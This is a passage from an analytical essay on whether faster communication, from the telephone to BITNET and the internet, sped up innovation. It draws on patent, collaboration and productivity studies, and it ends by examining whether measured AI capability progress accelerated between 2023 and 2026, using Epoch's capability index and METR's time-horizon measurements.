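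In the growth model, the telephone, radio and jets would have had to make each researcher roughly thirty times as productive by 1970 to account for the whole rise in growth on their own. This assumes that ideas would otherwise have kept growing at 0.5% a year and that β is 3, Jones's approximate value for the American economy. Fifty years of growth at 1.9% would have left the stock of ideas at about twice the level it would have reached at 0.5%, so the next 1% gain would have taken eight times as much research. Growth was also nearly four times as fast, and the required increase in productivity is the product of the two.

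If all of the 14% gain in ideas from a 50% improvement in researchers' productivity had come between 1920 and 1970, it would have added slightly less than 0.3 percentage points to annual growth, or about a fifth of the increase in growth over the earlier period. If productivity had risen only 1.11-fold, as in the waiting-time example, the share would have been about a twentieth.

These shares depend heavily on β. If β was only 1 in this period, a 50% improvement in communication could account for more than half of the faster growth, although not all of that gain would have arrived by 1970. The tenfold increase in industrial researchers could more easily explain the size of the acceleration. Even if duplicated work meant that ten times as many researchers found only three times as many ideas, the effect would still be much larger than that of the improvement in communication.

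Communication may also have strengthened some of the other causes. A company with a central laboratory and factories in several states needed telephones to run them, and the jet study suggests that faster travel made it easier to open research sites far from headquarters. Crediting organized research with all the resulting growth would understate communication's contribution, but there is no obvious way to separate the two effects.

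Telephones and radios could raise productivity without helping researchers. Field argues that businesses used communications to get more out of the same equipment. For example, a taxi company with two-way radio can send the nearest free cab to each customer and carry more passengers with the same number of cars. This raises national productivity, but the company has invented only a better way to run its taxis.

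## Computer networks and the internet, 1981 to the 2020s

Researchers were among the first to use computer networks, which makes networks a better test of whether communication speeds up innovation than the telegraph or radio. Researchers could also email each other long arguments, tables of data and draft papers, and sending an email to a hundred people cost almost no more than sending it to one.

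### Predictions about research

The people who planned computer networks expected them to help with research, whereas forecasts about the telegraph and radio hardly mentioned invention. In a 1962 report, the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to "augment" human intellect. A shorter version, *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (Engelbart, 1963), defines this as making people better at approaching, understanding and solving complex problems, partly by helping them understand "more quickly". The definition doesn't include a size or date for this speed-up. Engelbart also wanted the people who built these tools to use them first, so that each improvement would help them make the next.

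In *The Computer as a Communication Device* (1968), J. C. R. Licklider and Robert Taylor predicted that "in a few years" people would communicate better through a machine than face to face. Licklider was a psychologist and computer scientist at MIT, and Taylor ran the computing office of ARPA, the American military research agency that was about to build its own network. They had just attended a technical meeting held through a computer. The participants estimated that they had done in two days what might normally have taken a week, which is two and a half times as fast if a week is five working days. But the estimate came from only one meeting, and the participants were all in the same room.

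By the 1990s, the boldest claims were about the whole economy. In "The Long Boom", a 1997 article in *Wired*, Peter Schwartz and Peter Leyden wrote that the world economy could eventually double every dozen years, or grow by about 6% a year. The economy actually took about twice as long to double. The economist Paul Krugman predicted in 1998 that by about 2005 it would be clear that the internet had affected the economy no more than the fax machine had. Both forecasts included a size and a date, but neither was about the rate of innovation.

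In *Reinventing Discovery* (2011), Nielsen argues that online tools were starting the most dramatic change in science for more than 300 years. One of his main examples is the Polymath Project. In early 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers used his blog to invite anyone to help him find a new proof of a known theorem. After 37 days and about 800 comments from 27 people, he announced that they had probably succeeded. This shows that strangers can do serious mathematics together online, but we don't know how long Gowers would have taken alone. Nielsen did not estimate how much faster science as a whole would become.

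### BITNET and university patents

The best natural experiment comes from BITNET, an academic network. Ira Fuchs and Greydon Freeman started it in May 1981 by linking the City University of New York to Yale. It offered email, instant messages, file transfer and mailing lists, which eventually covered almost 3,000 topics. One list helped organic chemists exchange papers and find collaborators. BITNET had no web pages or search engines, so it is better evidence for the effect of cheap written messages than for the effect of the modern internet.

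A university joined BITNET by leasing a telephone line to an existing member and agreeing to let a later member connect through its computers. The network linked 3 American universities in 1981, 133 in 1985 and 365 in 1990. Directors of university computing centres, not individual scientists, decided when to join, so a sudden improvement in a university's research probably didn't determine the date.

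Wernsdorf, Nagler and Watzinger (2022), in *ICT, Collaboration, and Innovation*, used these dates for a staggered rollout study. They counted university-owned patents with inventors within 15 miles of a campus, and compared each newly connected university with those that had not yet joined. Patenting in the two groups had followed similar trends before the connection. In the year of connection and the four years after it, connected universities gained an average of 0.3 patents a year per 100,000 local people. The gap opened in the year after they joined and then widened.

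Wernsdorf and colleagues describe this as an increase of about 34%, but they divide the gain by the level of patenting after connection, which already includes the gain. Dividing it by the level expected without BITNET gives an increase of about 50%. Their Poisson model, which estimates percentage changes directly, gives only about 11%. That estimate is so much lower partly because many universities had hardly any patents.

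The 11% is the safer estimate because, as with the Atlantic cable, a general rise in patenting can look like an effect of the network when only counts are compared. University patenting was growing anyway in the 1980s, after the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 let universities own patents from federally funded research, and universities with many patents may have joined BITNET early. But the researchers also found an effect at universities without a patent-licensing office, so the Act probably doesn't explain all of it.

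The table shows which kinds of patents increased. The extra patents and averages are yearly figures per 100,000 local people.

| University patents | Extra patents after joining BITNET | Average in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| One inventor | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Several inventors, in a team with a new member | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Several inventors who had all patented together before | 0.05 | 0.03 |
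| Linked to scientific papers | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| Not linked to scientific papers | 0.01 (could be chance) | 0.20 |
| Universities in less densely populated areas | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Universities in more densely populated areas | 0.05 | 0.12 |

Teams with a new member account for more than half of the gain. Joint patents between inventors at different BITNET universities grew fastest, increasing sevenfold from a very low level. Connected universities also began to cite more patents from other BITNET universities. These results fit the idea that the network helped people find collaborators and learn about their work, benefits that a simple calculation of time spent waiting for letters would not include.

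Almost all the extra patents were linked to science, meaning that they cited a research paper or another patent that cited one. Patents without such a link showed no clear change, but the 95% confidence interval for them runs from −0.13 to 0.15, so BITNET could have raised them by as much as three quarters of their average. The network may also have made papers easier to find and cite, which would move some patents into the linked group without changing the inventions.

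The gain outside cities looks large partly because it is measured per resident. Suppose 150,000 people live near a rural campus and 2 million near an urban one. The estimates then imply about 0.9 extra patents a year near the rural campus and 1.0 near the urban one. Rural universities gained more patents per local resident, but they may not have added more to the national total.

The extra patents also seem to have been less important than usual. Citations per patent fell by about 13% after a university joined. If the number of patents rose by only 11%, total citations would hardly have changed. Wernsdorf and colleagues find a clear rise in patents weighted by citations, but that estimate comes from the same comparison of counts as the 34% figure.

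### Who worked with whom

Scientific papers give a more direct record of collaboration. Agrawal and Goldfarb (2006), in *Restructuring Research*, studied 270 American universities that published in seven leading electrical engineering journals between 1981 and 1991. For every pair of universities, they recorded whether researchers from both had written a paper together each year. Such collaboration became about 40% more likely once both universities had joined BITNET, but no more likely if only one had. We would expect this, since both had to be connected to email each other.

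Agrawal and Goldfarb then divided the universities into three equal groups by their past research funding. Collaboration between top and middle universities rose by 133%, while collaboration between top universities showed no clear gain. Middle universities also published more papers in these journals after connecting. One possible reason is that researchers at top universities ran experiments on expensive equipment and sent the data to colleagues elsewhere for analysis.

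The gain for top and middle universities was several times larger when they were close together, as MIT and Northeastern University are in the Boston area. Jets, by contrast, had the largest effect on citations between distant places. Email may have been most useful to people who could also meet easily, because they could agree on a project in person and then exchange data and drafts.

Agrawal and Goldfarb point out that none of this shows that engineers discovered more. The seven journals did not expand over the decade, so a middle-tier university could publish more only if others published less. The 40% increase was also from a low base, since in an average year only about one pair of universities in 750 produced a joint paper.

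Companies got the internet about ten years later. *From wires to partners* (Forman and van Zeebroeck, 2011) compared pairs of research locations within large American manufacturers from 1992 to 1998. When both locations had basic internet access, their inventors became 1.7 percentage points more likely to share a patent in a given year, an increase of about 23% over the average of 7.35%. Access at only one location made no difference. In an earlier conference version, Forman and van Zeebroeck (2010) found that the link between internet access and shared patents was strongest for pairs of successful locations that had different specialities and had not worked together before.

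Internet access had no detectable effect on patents by colleagues in the same place or by lone inventors. A fall could have gone undetected, so we can't tell whether the joint patents were additional or whether companies had moved work away from local teams. Only 12% of the pairs had access at both locations in 1996, and 58% in 1998, so most inventors had used the internet for no more than two or three years when the study ended. Inventors may take a decade to respond to better mail, and the same could be true of email.

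### National productivity during the internet era

These studies find changes in who works together, and in one case a rise in patents. If networks had greatly sped up innovation across the economy, American productivity should eventually have grown faster. The table gives rounded averages from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics for output per hour in nonfarm businesses.

| Period | Growth per year |
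|---|---|
| 1948–1973 | 2.8% |
| 1973–1995 | 1.5% |
| 1995–2004 | 3.0% |
| 2004–2019 | 1.4% |
| 2019–2025 | About 2% |

Growth in output per hour slowed in the early 1970s, before most researchers had heard of computer networks. It stayed slow while BITNET spread through universities, doubled just as businesses began using the web, and fell back after 2004. This looks like a temporary acceleration. Nine years of growth at 3% instead of 1.5% raised the level of output per hour substantially, to about 14% above the earlier trend. The period since 2019 is harder to interpret because it is short and includes the pandemic, when many low-paid service workers lost their jobs, which raised average output per hour.

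Total factor productivity followed a similar path. Gordon estimates that it grew by about 0.6% a year from 1970 to 1994, 1.0% from 1994 to 2004 and 0.4% from 2004 to 2014. Even the 1994 to 2004 rate was well below the 1.9% of 1920 to 1970.

Better communication may not have caused most of the rise after 1995. *A Retrospective Look at the U.S. Productivity Growth Resurgence* (Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh, 2008) attributes the first few years of it mainly to faster progress in making computers and to companies buying more of them. After 2000, more of the growth came from industries that used computers. A cheaper computer can raise a company's output without being on a network, so crediting the internet with the whole 14% would overstate its effect.

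The networks also improved without a sudden jump that might help date their effect on innovation. AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years' progress in the capacity of transatlantic cables between 1956 and 2018, or in the performance of optical fibre from 1975 to 2000. For telecommunications as a whole, it calculates that fibre would be a jump of 27 years' progress if the earlier trend had been exponential, but earlier progress was faster than exponential, and the jump disappears on the trend that fits better.

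Transatlantic cable capacity grew unusually fast between 1996 and 2001, then stagnated for about 15 years. AI Impacts suggests that telecommunications companies invested too much during the dot-com boom and then had spare capacity. The accelerations in cable capacity and productivity overlapped, but the same investment boom could have affected both.

### Why local gains might not show nationally

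The simplest explanation is that the measured gains were small compared with the economy. Around the universities in the BITNET study, companies with no university connection averaged about 9.3 patents a year per 100,000 people, roughly thirty times the university figure. An extra 0.3 university patents would raise the combined total by about 3%. On the 11% estimate, the rise would be 0.3%. Companies might have gained from BITNET indirectly. Wernsdorf and colleagues found no clear effect on company patents, but the margin of error was too wide to rule out a gain as large as the universities'.

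Ideas may also have become harder to find. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared the growth of total factor productivity with the research effort behind it. They estimate that American research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41, or about 5% a year. At that rate, research effort has to double every 13 years to keep growth constant. An 11% improvement in researchers' productivity would offset about two years of decline, and a 50% improvement would offset about eight.

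Computer chips are a useful check because chip engineers had good computers and networks earlier than most people. Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity in the industry fell by almost 7% a year. Networks did not stop this decline, although it might have been faster without them.

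The size of the decline for the whole economy is less certain. The calculation treats research spending as an attempt to raise productivity, but a company may instead be trying to create a new flavour of yogurt or get around a rival's patent. If such spending has grown faster than the rest, the national figures overstate how much harder ideas have become to find. The results for chips avoid this problem because they use a physical measure of progress, but other industries may differ.

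Networks may also have moved research between places without increasing the total. This must be partly true for the electrical engineering journals, since their space was limited. The evidence for patents is less clear. A connected university could have attracted collaborators who would otherwise have worked with people at an unconnected one, and the BITNET study would count that as a gain.

Companies may also have needed time to reorganize. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow complained, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David replied that American factories had taken about four decades to benefit fully from electricity. His argument fits the faster productivity growth after 1995 well, but it doesn't fit the slowdown after 2004, because by then more companies were online and they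 had had longer to adapt.

Some of the benefits of reorganization may be missing from official statistics. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, argue that training staff and redesigning work are investments that statisticians mostly don't count. Counting the investments of this kind that accompany computer hardware and software would put American total factor productivity at the end of 2017 about 16% above the official level. This large correction covers all uses of computers, not just communication.

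Official statistics also miss the value of free services. A search engine may save a chemist an hour a day, but measured output rises only if the chemist's employer sells more. Syverson (2017), in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown*, tested whether such benefits could explain the fall in productivity growth after 2004. By his estimate, they would have to be worth at least $2.7 trillion a year, far more than existing estimates of the value of internet services. The slowdown was also no larger in countries that used more information technology, where free services should have hidden more growth if they were the explanation. Unmeasured output is therefore a weak explanation for the slowdown, but it does make productivity a poor guide to inventions that people give away, such as free software.

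Finally, growth might have fallen further without the internet. If β is 3, as Jones suggests for the American economy, making researchers 11% more productive would eventually raise the stock of ideas by about 3.5%. Spread over thirty years, that would add about 0.1 percentage points to annual growth, too little to detect in national data. Making them 50% more productive would add about 0.45 points a year if the full gain arrived in that time. That is roughly all the growth Gordon estimates for 2004 to 2014, so without that improvement the stock of ideas would hardly have grown.

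This explanation is plausible, but national figures can't test it. Someone could make the same claim about the fax machine or any other technology that arrived during a slowdown. The small size of the measured gains and the fall in research productivity have better support because both rest on direct measurements. Together they would be enough to hide an effect like the one in the BITNET study.

### Have papers and patents become less disruptive?

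If networks made researchers better at finding and combining ideas, we might expect more work that changes the direction of a field. Park, Leahey and Funk (2021), in *The decline of disruptive science and technology*, claim that the average paper or patent has instead become much less disruptive. They use the CD index, which checks whether later authors still cite a paper's own sources once the paper exists. It counts the later works that cite the paper alone (a), those that cite both the paper and its sources (b), and those that cite only the sources (c):

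CD = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

If 60 later papers cite the new paper alone, 20 cite both it and its sources, and 20 cite only its sources, the index is 0.4. A value of 1 means the paper has completely replaced its sources, and −1 means every later paper that cites it also cites its sources. James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62 after five years. A Nobel-winning 1965 paper that extended existing theorems about electrons scores −0.22.

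Across 25 million papers, the average disruptiveness score fell between 1945 and 2010, from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to 0 in the physical sciences. Across 3.5 million American patents, the average for computers and communications fell from 0.30 in 1980 to 0.06 in 2010. Titles also used a narrower range of words. But the number of highly disruptive papers and patents stayed almost constant, so the average fell because the number of less disruptive works grew. This would fit with falling research productivity, since many more researchers were producing about the same number of major breakthroughs.

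The timing gives little reason to blame the internet. The averages for papers fell fastest in the early decades, and the decline for patents began to level off between 2000 and 2005, when the web was becoming part of everyday work. Park and colleagues think the declines are partly due to researchers now drawing on a narrower range of earlier work. They found that authors increasingly cited the same popular papers, their own papers, and older work.

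Critics think that much of the decline comes from missing data. Holst and colleagues (2024) point out in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* that a paper automatically scores 1 if the database lists none of its references. No later paper can be counted as citing those references, so b and c are both zero. Databases are more likely to lack references for old papers. Suppose 40% of papers from 1945 and 3% of papers from 2010 have no listed references, and the rest in each year average zero. The average score would fall from 0.4 to 0.03 without any change in how scientists work.

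Patent data have a similar problem because they begin in 1976. A patent from 1980 mostly cites patents from before 1976, so the database omits most of its sources, which makes it look more disruptive than it was. Macher, Rutzer and Weder (2024), in *Is There a Secular Decline in Disruptive Patents?*, found that much of the decline in disruptiveness disappeared once they corrected for the missing citations.

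Park and colleagues replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025). They removed the papers without references, used the critics' own dataset, and still found a statistically significant decline. They also argued that this dataset had nearly three times as many such papers as their original one, which would exaggerate the problem. But with millions of papers, even a tiny decline can be statistically significant, so the dispute is now mostly about whether the remaining decline is large enough to matter. The original figures of over 90% are not a safe measure of how much science has changed.

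### Search engines and remote teams

Online search could narrow research by sending everyone to the same papers. The sociologist James Evans (2008), in *Electronic Publication and the Narrowing of Science and Scholarship*, used a database of 34 million articles to study how citations changed as journals put their issues online. Researchers began to cite newer articles and fewer distinct ones. He suggests that people leafing through printed journals came across work they had not been looking for, while search results and links led online readers quickly to the prevailing view.

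Other citation studies found different patterns. *The Decline in the Concentration of Citations, 1900–2007* (Larivière, Gingras and Archambault, 2009) found that citations had become more evenly spread across papers. Park and colleagues, like Evans, report more concentration, but they also find that authors were citing older work, not newer. These studies use different samples and measures, so search may have narrowed reading in some fields but not in science as a whole. Evans's comparison is the most relevant to the internet because it uses the dates when journals went online, but those journals may also have been changing in other ways.

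Networks also made it easier to work with people far away, but remote teams may produce fewer breakthroughs. Lin, Frey and Wu (2023), in *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas*, examined 20 million papers and 4 million patents from the past half century. Remote teams were less likely to produce disruptive work than teams in one place. Members of remote teams were more likely to share technical tasks, such as analysing data, than to develop the original idea together. The study uses a version of the disruption index, but missing references are less of a problem here because it compares remote and local teams from the same period. A larger problem is that people choose their teams, and they may use remote ones for projects that were never likely to be disruptive.

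In *Virtual Communication Curbs Creative Idea Generation* (2022), Melanie Brucks and Jonathan Levav avoided this problem by randomly assigning pairs to meet in person or by video. In their laboratory experiment, the video pairs came up with about 15% fewer creative ideas. In-person pairs also did better in a second experiment, with almost 1,500 engineers at a telecommunications company. The video pairs were no worse at choosing the best idea from their list. The tasks were short, so the result may not apply to research teams that work together for years. The experiments also don't count ideas from people who could never have met without a network.

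## Whether measured AI progress has accelerated, 2023 to 2026

A historian of the telegraph may have fifty years of noisy patent counts from both before and after its introduction. Data on AI progress cover only a few years, but AI systems improve so quickly that a change in the rate can show up within a year or two. The argument about whether progress has accelerated relies mostly on two data series. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many tests into one score for each AI model. The time horizon measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they would take a skilled person.

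### Many benchmarks on one scale

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks. Most are useful for only a year or two, because early models score close to zero and later ones close to 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe a way of joining them. They give each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α (alpha):

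score = σ(α · (C − D))

σ (sigma) is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If α is 1, a model one unit better scores 73%, and a model two units better scores 88%. A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that come closest to all the known scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Two models need not have taken the same test, as long as other models link the tests they did take. Release dates play no part in the calculation, so it does not assume that models improve over time.

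Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes the results as the ECI. The index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, at 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. A straight line on the index means the best score rises by the same number of points every year. Nobody can say what a one-point gain means in practice. *General capability*, a forum post, compares ECI points to IQ points, where the step from 115 to 130 is not necessarily as large as the step from 85 to 100.

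### Tasks measured in human hours

METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, uses a more concrete unit. It pays professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve for the chance of success:

chance of success = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs, and β (unrelated to the β in the growth model) controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time, so h is its 50% time horizon. The horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long the AI works on it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents usually finish several times faster than people when they succeed. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon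 does not mean an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, reported that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, going from 8 hours to 16 takes as long as going from 1 hour to 2. The later step adds eight times as many hours, so it looks much steeper on a linear graph, but the growth rate is the same and progress has not accelerated. METR plots horizons on a logarithmic scale, where steady doubling makes a straight line and an acceleration would make the line steeper.

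A straight line on the ECI seems to correspond to roughly exponential growth in the time horizon. Ho and colleagues found that capability scores rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the time horizon, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit). The best models' scores were rising by 0.55 a year on the paper's scale, which they convert to a 7.6-fold increase in the horizon each year, or a doubling about every four months.

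The two series could still diverge at high capability levels. A model just reliable enough to complete half of the tasks at any length would have an infinite time horizon without being infinitely capable. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives this as a reason not to use time horizons to look for explosive growth.

### Epoch's bend in April 2024

In December 2025, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* tested for an acceleration using the 17 models from the previous four years that had set a new record when they came out. Epoch fitted two straight lines that met at a bend, trying 5,000 dates for the bend and choosing the one with the smallest squared errors, which was 8 April 2024. The record score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it. The later rate is 1.85 times the earlier one, which Epoch rounds to a 90% acceleration.

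The uncertainty is large. Epoch's 90% interval for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3.1 times, and its interval for the date is March 2023 to August 2024. Epoch's figures imply that adding the bend to a single line cuts the squared error by about 42%. The bend still does better than a single line on two standard scores that penalize extra parameters. However, the penalty treats the date as one ordinary parameter, even though Epoch searched thousands of dates to find it. The Quandt-Andrews thresholds do not apply to trend lines, so they would not help.

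Ho and colleagues tested this kind of search on artificial scores. When capabilities suddenly started rising twice as fast, their procedure usually detected the change within two or three months. When there was no acceleration, it still reported one 38% of the time on average, with a range of 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the series. If the procedure never missed an acceleration, and we initially put the probability of one at 50%, a detection would raise that probability only to about 72%. They also found that the real scores began rising 1.95 times as fast in April 2024, just short of the doubling they had set as their threshold.

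Better evidence came from testing whether the bend helped to predict later scores, because a bend that only fits noise should predict badly. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves, from a single straight line to one that rises to infinity at a fixed date. Epoch fitted each curve to early AI models' scores, measured its prediction errors over the next six months, then added one more model and repeated the process. It ran this test on the ECI, METR's horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual programming tasks.

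The first three showed strong evidence that progress had accelerated rather than followed a single straight line. A pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted them best. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the first of them, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, came out in September 2024. They started above the line for other models and then improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted the scores nearly as well, so the data support a speed-up but not a precise figure for it. For WeirdML, a single line predicted best, but that index has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a real change.

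### How the starting date changes the result

The choice of start date can make the acceleration look much larger. Epoch AI's *ECI frontier trend*, which uses data from 1 September 2026, gives OpenAI's GPT-4 a score of 126.2 in March 2023. The record reached 130 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, a rise of 3.0 points a year. In September 2024, o1-mini set a record of 136.6. Two years later, Epoch's page *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave OpenAI's newest model 167, a rise of about 15.4 points a year, or five times the earlier rate.

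Both calculations are correct, but the comparison is misleading because it starts on the day GPT-4 came out. The record rose by about 7 points in the year up to that day, mostly because of GPT-4, and by only 0.3 in the year after, so the comparison leaves out the jump but includes the lull that followed. The table repeats the calculation with earlier starting points, using the longer series from Epoch's December 2025 analysis. The last column compares each rate with a later rate of 15 points a year.

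| First model in the window | Release date | Points a year up to June 2024 | Apparent speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 8 December 2021 | 10.3 | 1.5 times |
| GLaM | 13 December 2021 | 8.3 | 1.8 times |
| GPT-3.5 | 15 March 2022 | 5.0 | 3.0 times |
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 3.3 | 4.5 times |

Moving the start by five days, from Gopher to GLaM, changes the earlier rate by a fifth. The scores of these early models are also very uncertain, since few of today's benchmarks existed when they came out. Epoch reduces the problem by fitting a line through all the records instead of joining two, but its results still depend on the period chosen. On its September 2026 page, Epoch starts the older trend at GPT-4 and finds 6 points a year for models without reasoning, against 14 for reasoning models. That is more than a twofold speed-up, compared with 1.85-fold when the series begins in 2021.

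As with the date of a break, a researcher should choose the window before looking at the graph, or show what happens with several.

### METR's doubling times

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives doubling times for three starting dates and compares a new set of 228 tasks with the old set of 170.

| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
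|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 195.8 days | 196.5 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165.3 days | 130.8 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days | 17 times |

The periods overlap, and the models in the bottom row also appear in the two rows above it, so the rows do not show three separate accelerations. The 2019 figure for the new tasks relies partly on old test results, because METR did not retest models from before 2023.

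The window that opens in 2024 has the same problem as the ECI window, but at the low end. On the new tasks, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and the November 2023 version had one of 3.6. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes in November 2025. The horizon doubled every 151 days if measured from the first GPT-4 and every 116 days if measured from the second, although the amount of progress was almost the same. The second figure is lower because it leaves out eight months in which the horizon barely changed. *METR Time Horizons* also notes that METR's first suggestion of a speed-up in 2024, made in early 2025, was based on only six models.

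The choice of tasks matters nearly as much. With the new set, METR's estimates for the two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The models had not changed, but lower estimates for the older models and a higher one for the newer model made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

A statistical mistake had also exaggerated the trend. Until 3 March 2026, METR's software included a penalty that made the fitted curves too shallow, which tended to lower the horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the correction reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. This changes the trend little, because a 20% fall removes about a third of one doubling, and the horizon had doubled more than six times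 between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. If the correction lowered only the latest models' horizons by 20%, an 89-day doubling time would become about 93 days.

Dror Poleg, who charts METR's published results, gives a later figure for METR's fitted doubling time of about 129 days since 2023, compared with 188 days over the whole series, using data up to April 2026. The whole series includes the recent fast years, so the doubling time before 2023 must have been longer than 188 days. Epoch's test for a bend in the trend of METR's horizons also found a speed-up, of 40% in October 2024, which was smaller and later than the one in the ECI.

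### Why horizons above 16 hours are unreliable

To estimate the task length at which a model's success rate falls to half, METR needs tasks that the model often fails, and it is running out of them. None of its tasks would take a person more than 30 hours. The January set had 31 tasks thought to take a person at least 8 hours, but METR had timed people on only 5 of these and estimated the rest. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called even the expanded set "nearly saturated". In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. It had added no newer model by 2 September.

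Claude Opus 4.6 is near the limit, with an estimated horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. If METR excludes the publicly available tasks, the estimate drops to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because this removes a few machine-learning tasks on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop only reflects how sensitive the estimate is to a handful of tasks.

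Opus 4.6 occasionally fails very short tasks. When METR changed those failures to successes, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record was strictly better. This happened because the fitted curve has only one slope. A few failures on easy tasks flatten the whole curve, and a flatter curve drops to 50% success at a longer task length.

The measurements are so uncertain that a single new model's result is weak evidence about the trend. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes, a range of more than two doublings, or over six months of progress at 89 days per doubling. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that METR's results show a trend over several years but not over shorter periods. In METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), one of the original study's main authors agrees that many people overstate how precise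 the measurements are. Time horizons have clearly grown overall, since even the lower estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is more than a hundred times GPT-4's horizon. It is much harder to tell whether they doubled every three months or every four and a half in the past year.

### Ceilings and changed tests

A single benchmark is a poor guide to acceleration, even when its scores are exact. Suppose a model's capability starts four units below a benchmark's difficulty and rises by one unit a year, and the benchmark has a slope of 1. The table shows the model's score over time.

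| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2% | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% | 98% |

Although the model improves at the same pace throughout, the yearly gain grows from 3 percentage points to 23 and then shrinks back to 3. An observer would report a dramatic acceleration in year 4 and a stall in year 8.

Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch's set of research-level mathematics problems, went through this whole range in little more than a year. QbitAI (2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, reports that the best score was about 5% at the launch in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch declared the benchmark saturated. That is very fast progress, but there is no earlier trend to compare it with, and the benchmark can't measure further improvement. The problem set also changed,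 from 50 problems at launch to 43 in the corrected version that Astra took.

The software used to test a model can affect its score as much as the questions do. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle environments that people can solve. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports two scores that the ARC Prize Foundation gave the model on the day it launched. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard test software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. Either score may suit a particular purpose, but someone who compared an older model's standard score with Astra's 99.9% would mistake the effect of the software for a change in the rate of progress.

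The ECI reduces the problem of ceilings by adding harder benchmarks as models approach the maximum score on older ones, but the changing set of tests makes scores harder to compare over time. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the index began using seven more benchmarks in July 2026 alone. Each addition can change the scores of older models. Between Epoch's December 2025 analysis and its September 2026 page, GPT-4's score differs by only 0.4 points, but the score of LLaMA-7B, a small model from 2023, differs by 4.5. Comparisons are therefore safest within one edition of the index. Ho and colleagues also think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models have yet done well.

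### One step or a continuing rise

In early 2025, a one-time increase in the growth rate in 2024 would have looked the same as continuing acceleration, but the two should look different by now. If growth were still accelerating, the ECI record should have risen faster in the second half of the reasoning period than in the first. It rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini (September 2024) to GPT-5 (August 2025), and by 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (June 2026).

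GPT-6 Astra's score of 167 is slightly above the 165.3 that Epoch's line projected for early September 2026, but well inside the 90% prediction interval of 162 to 171. On the ECI, the evidence favours one change in 2024 followed by steady growth of 14 to 15 points a year. The growth rate could still be rising slowly. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a summary of the paper, says that real accelerations may be more continuous than a single bend. If the line holds, the record will be about 170 at the end of December 2026, with an interval of 166 to 176 for a new record set then. A score above 176 would be a good sign that the rate had changed again.

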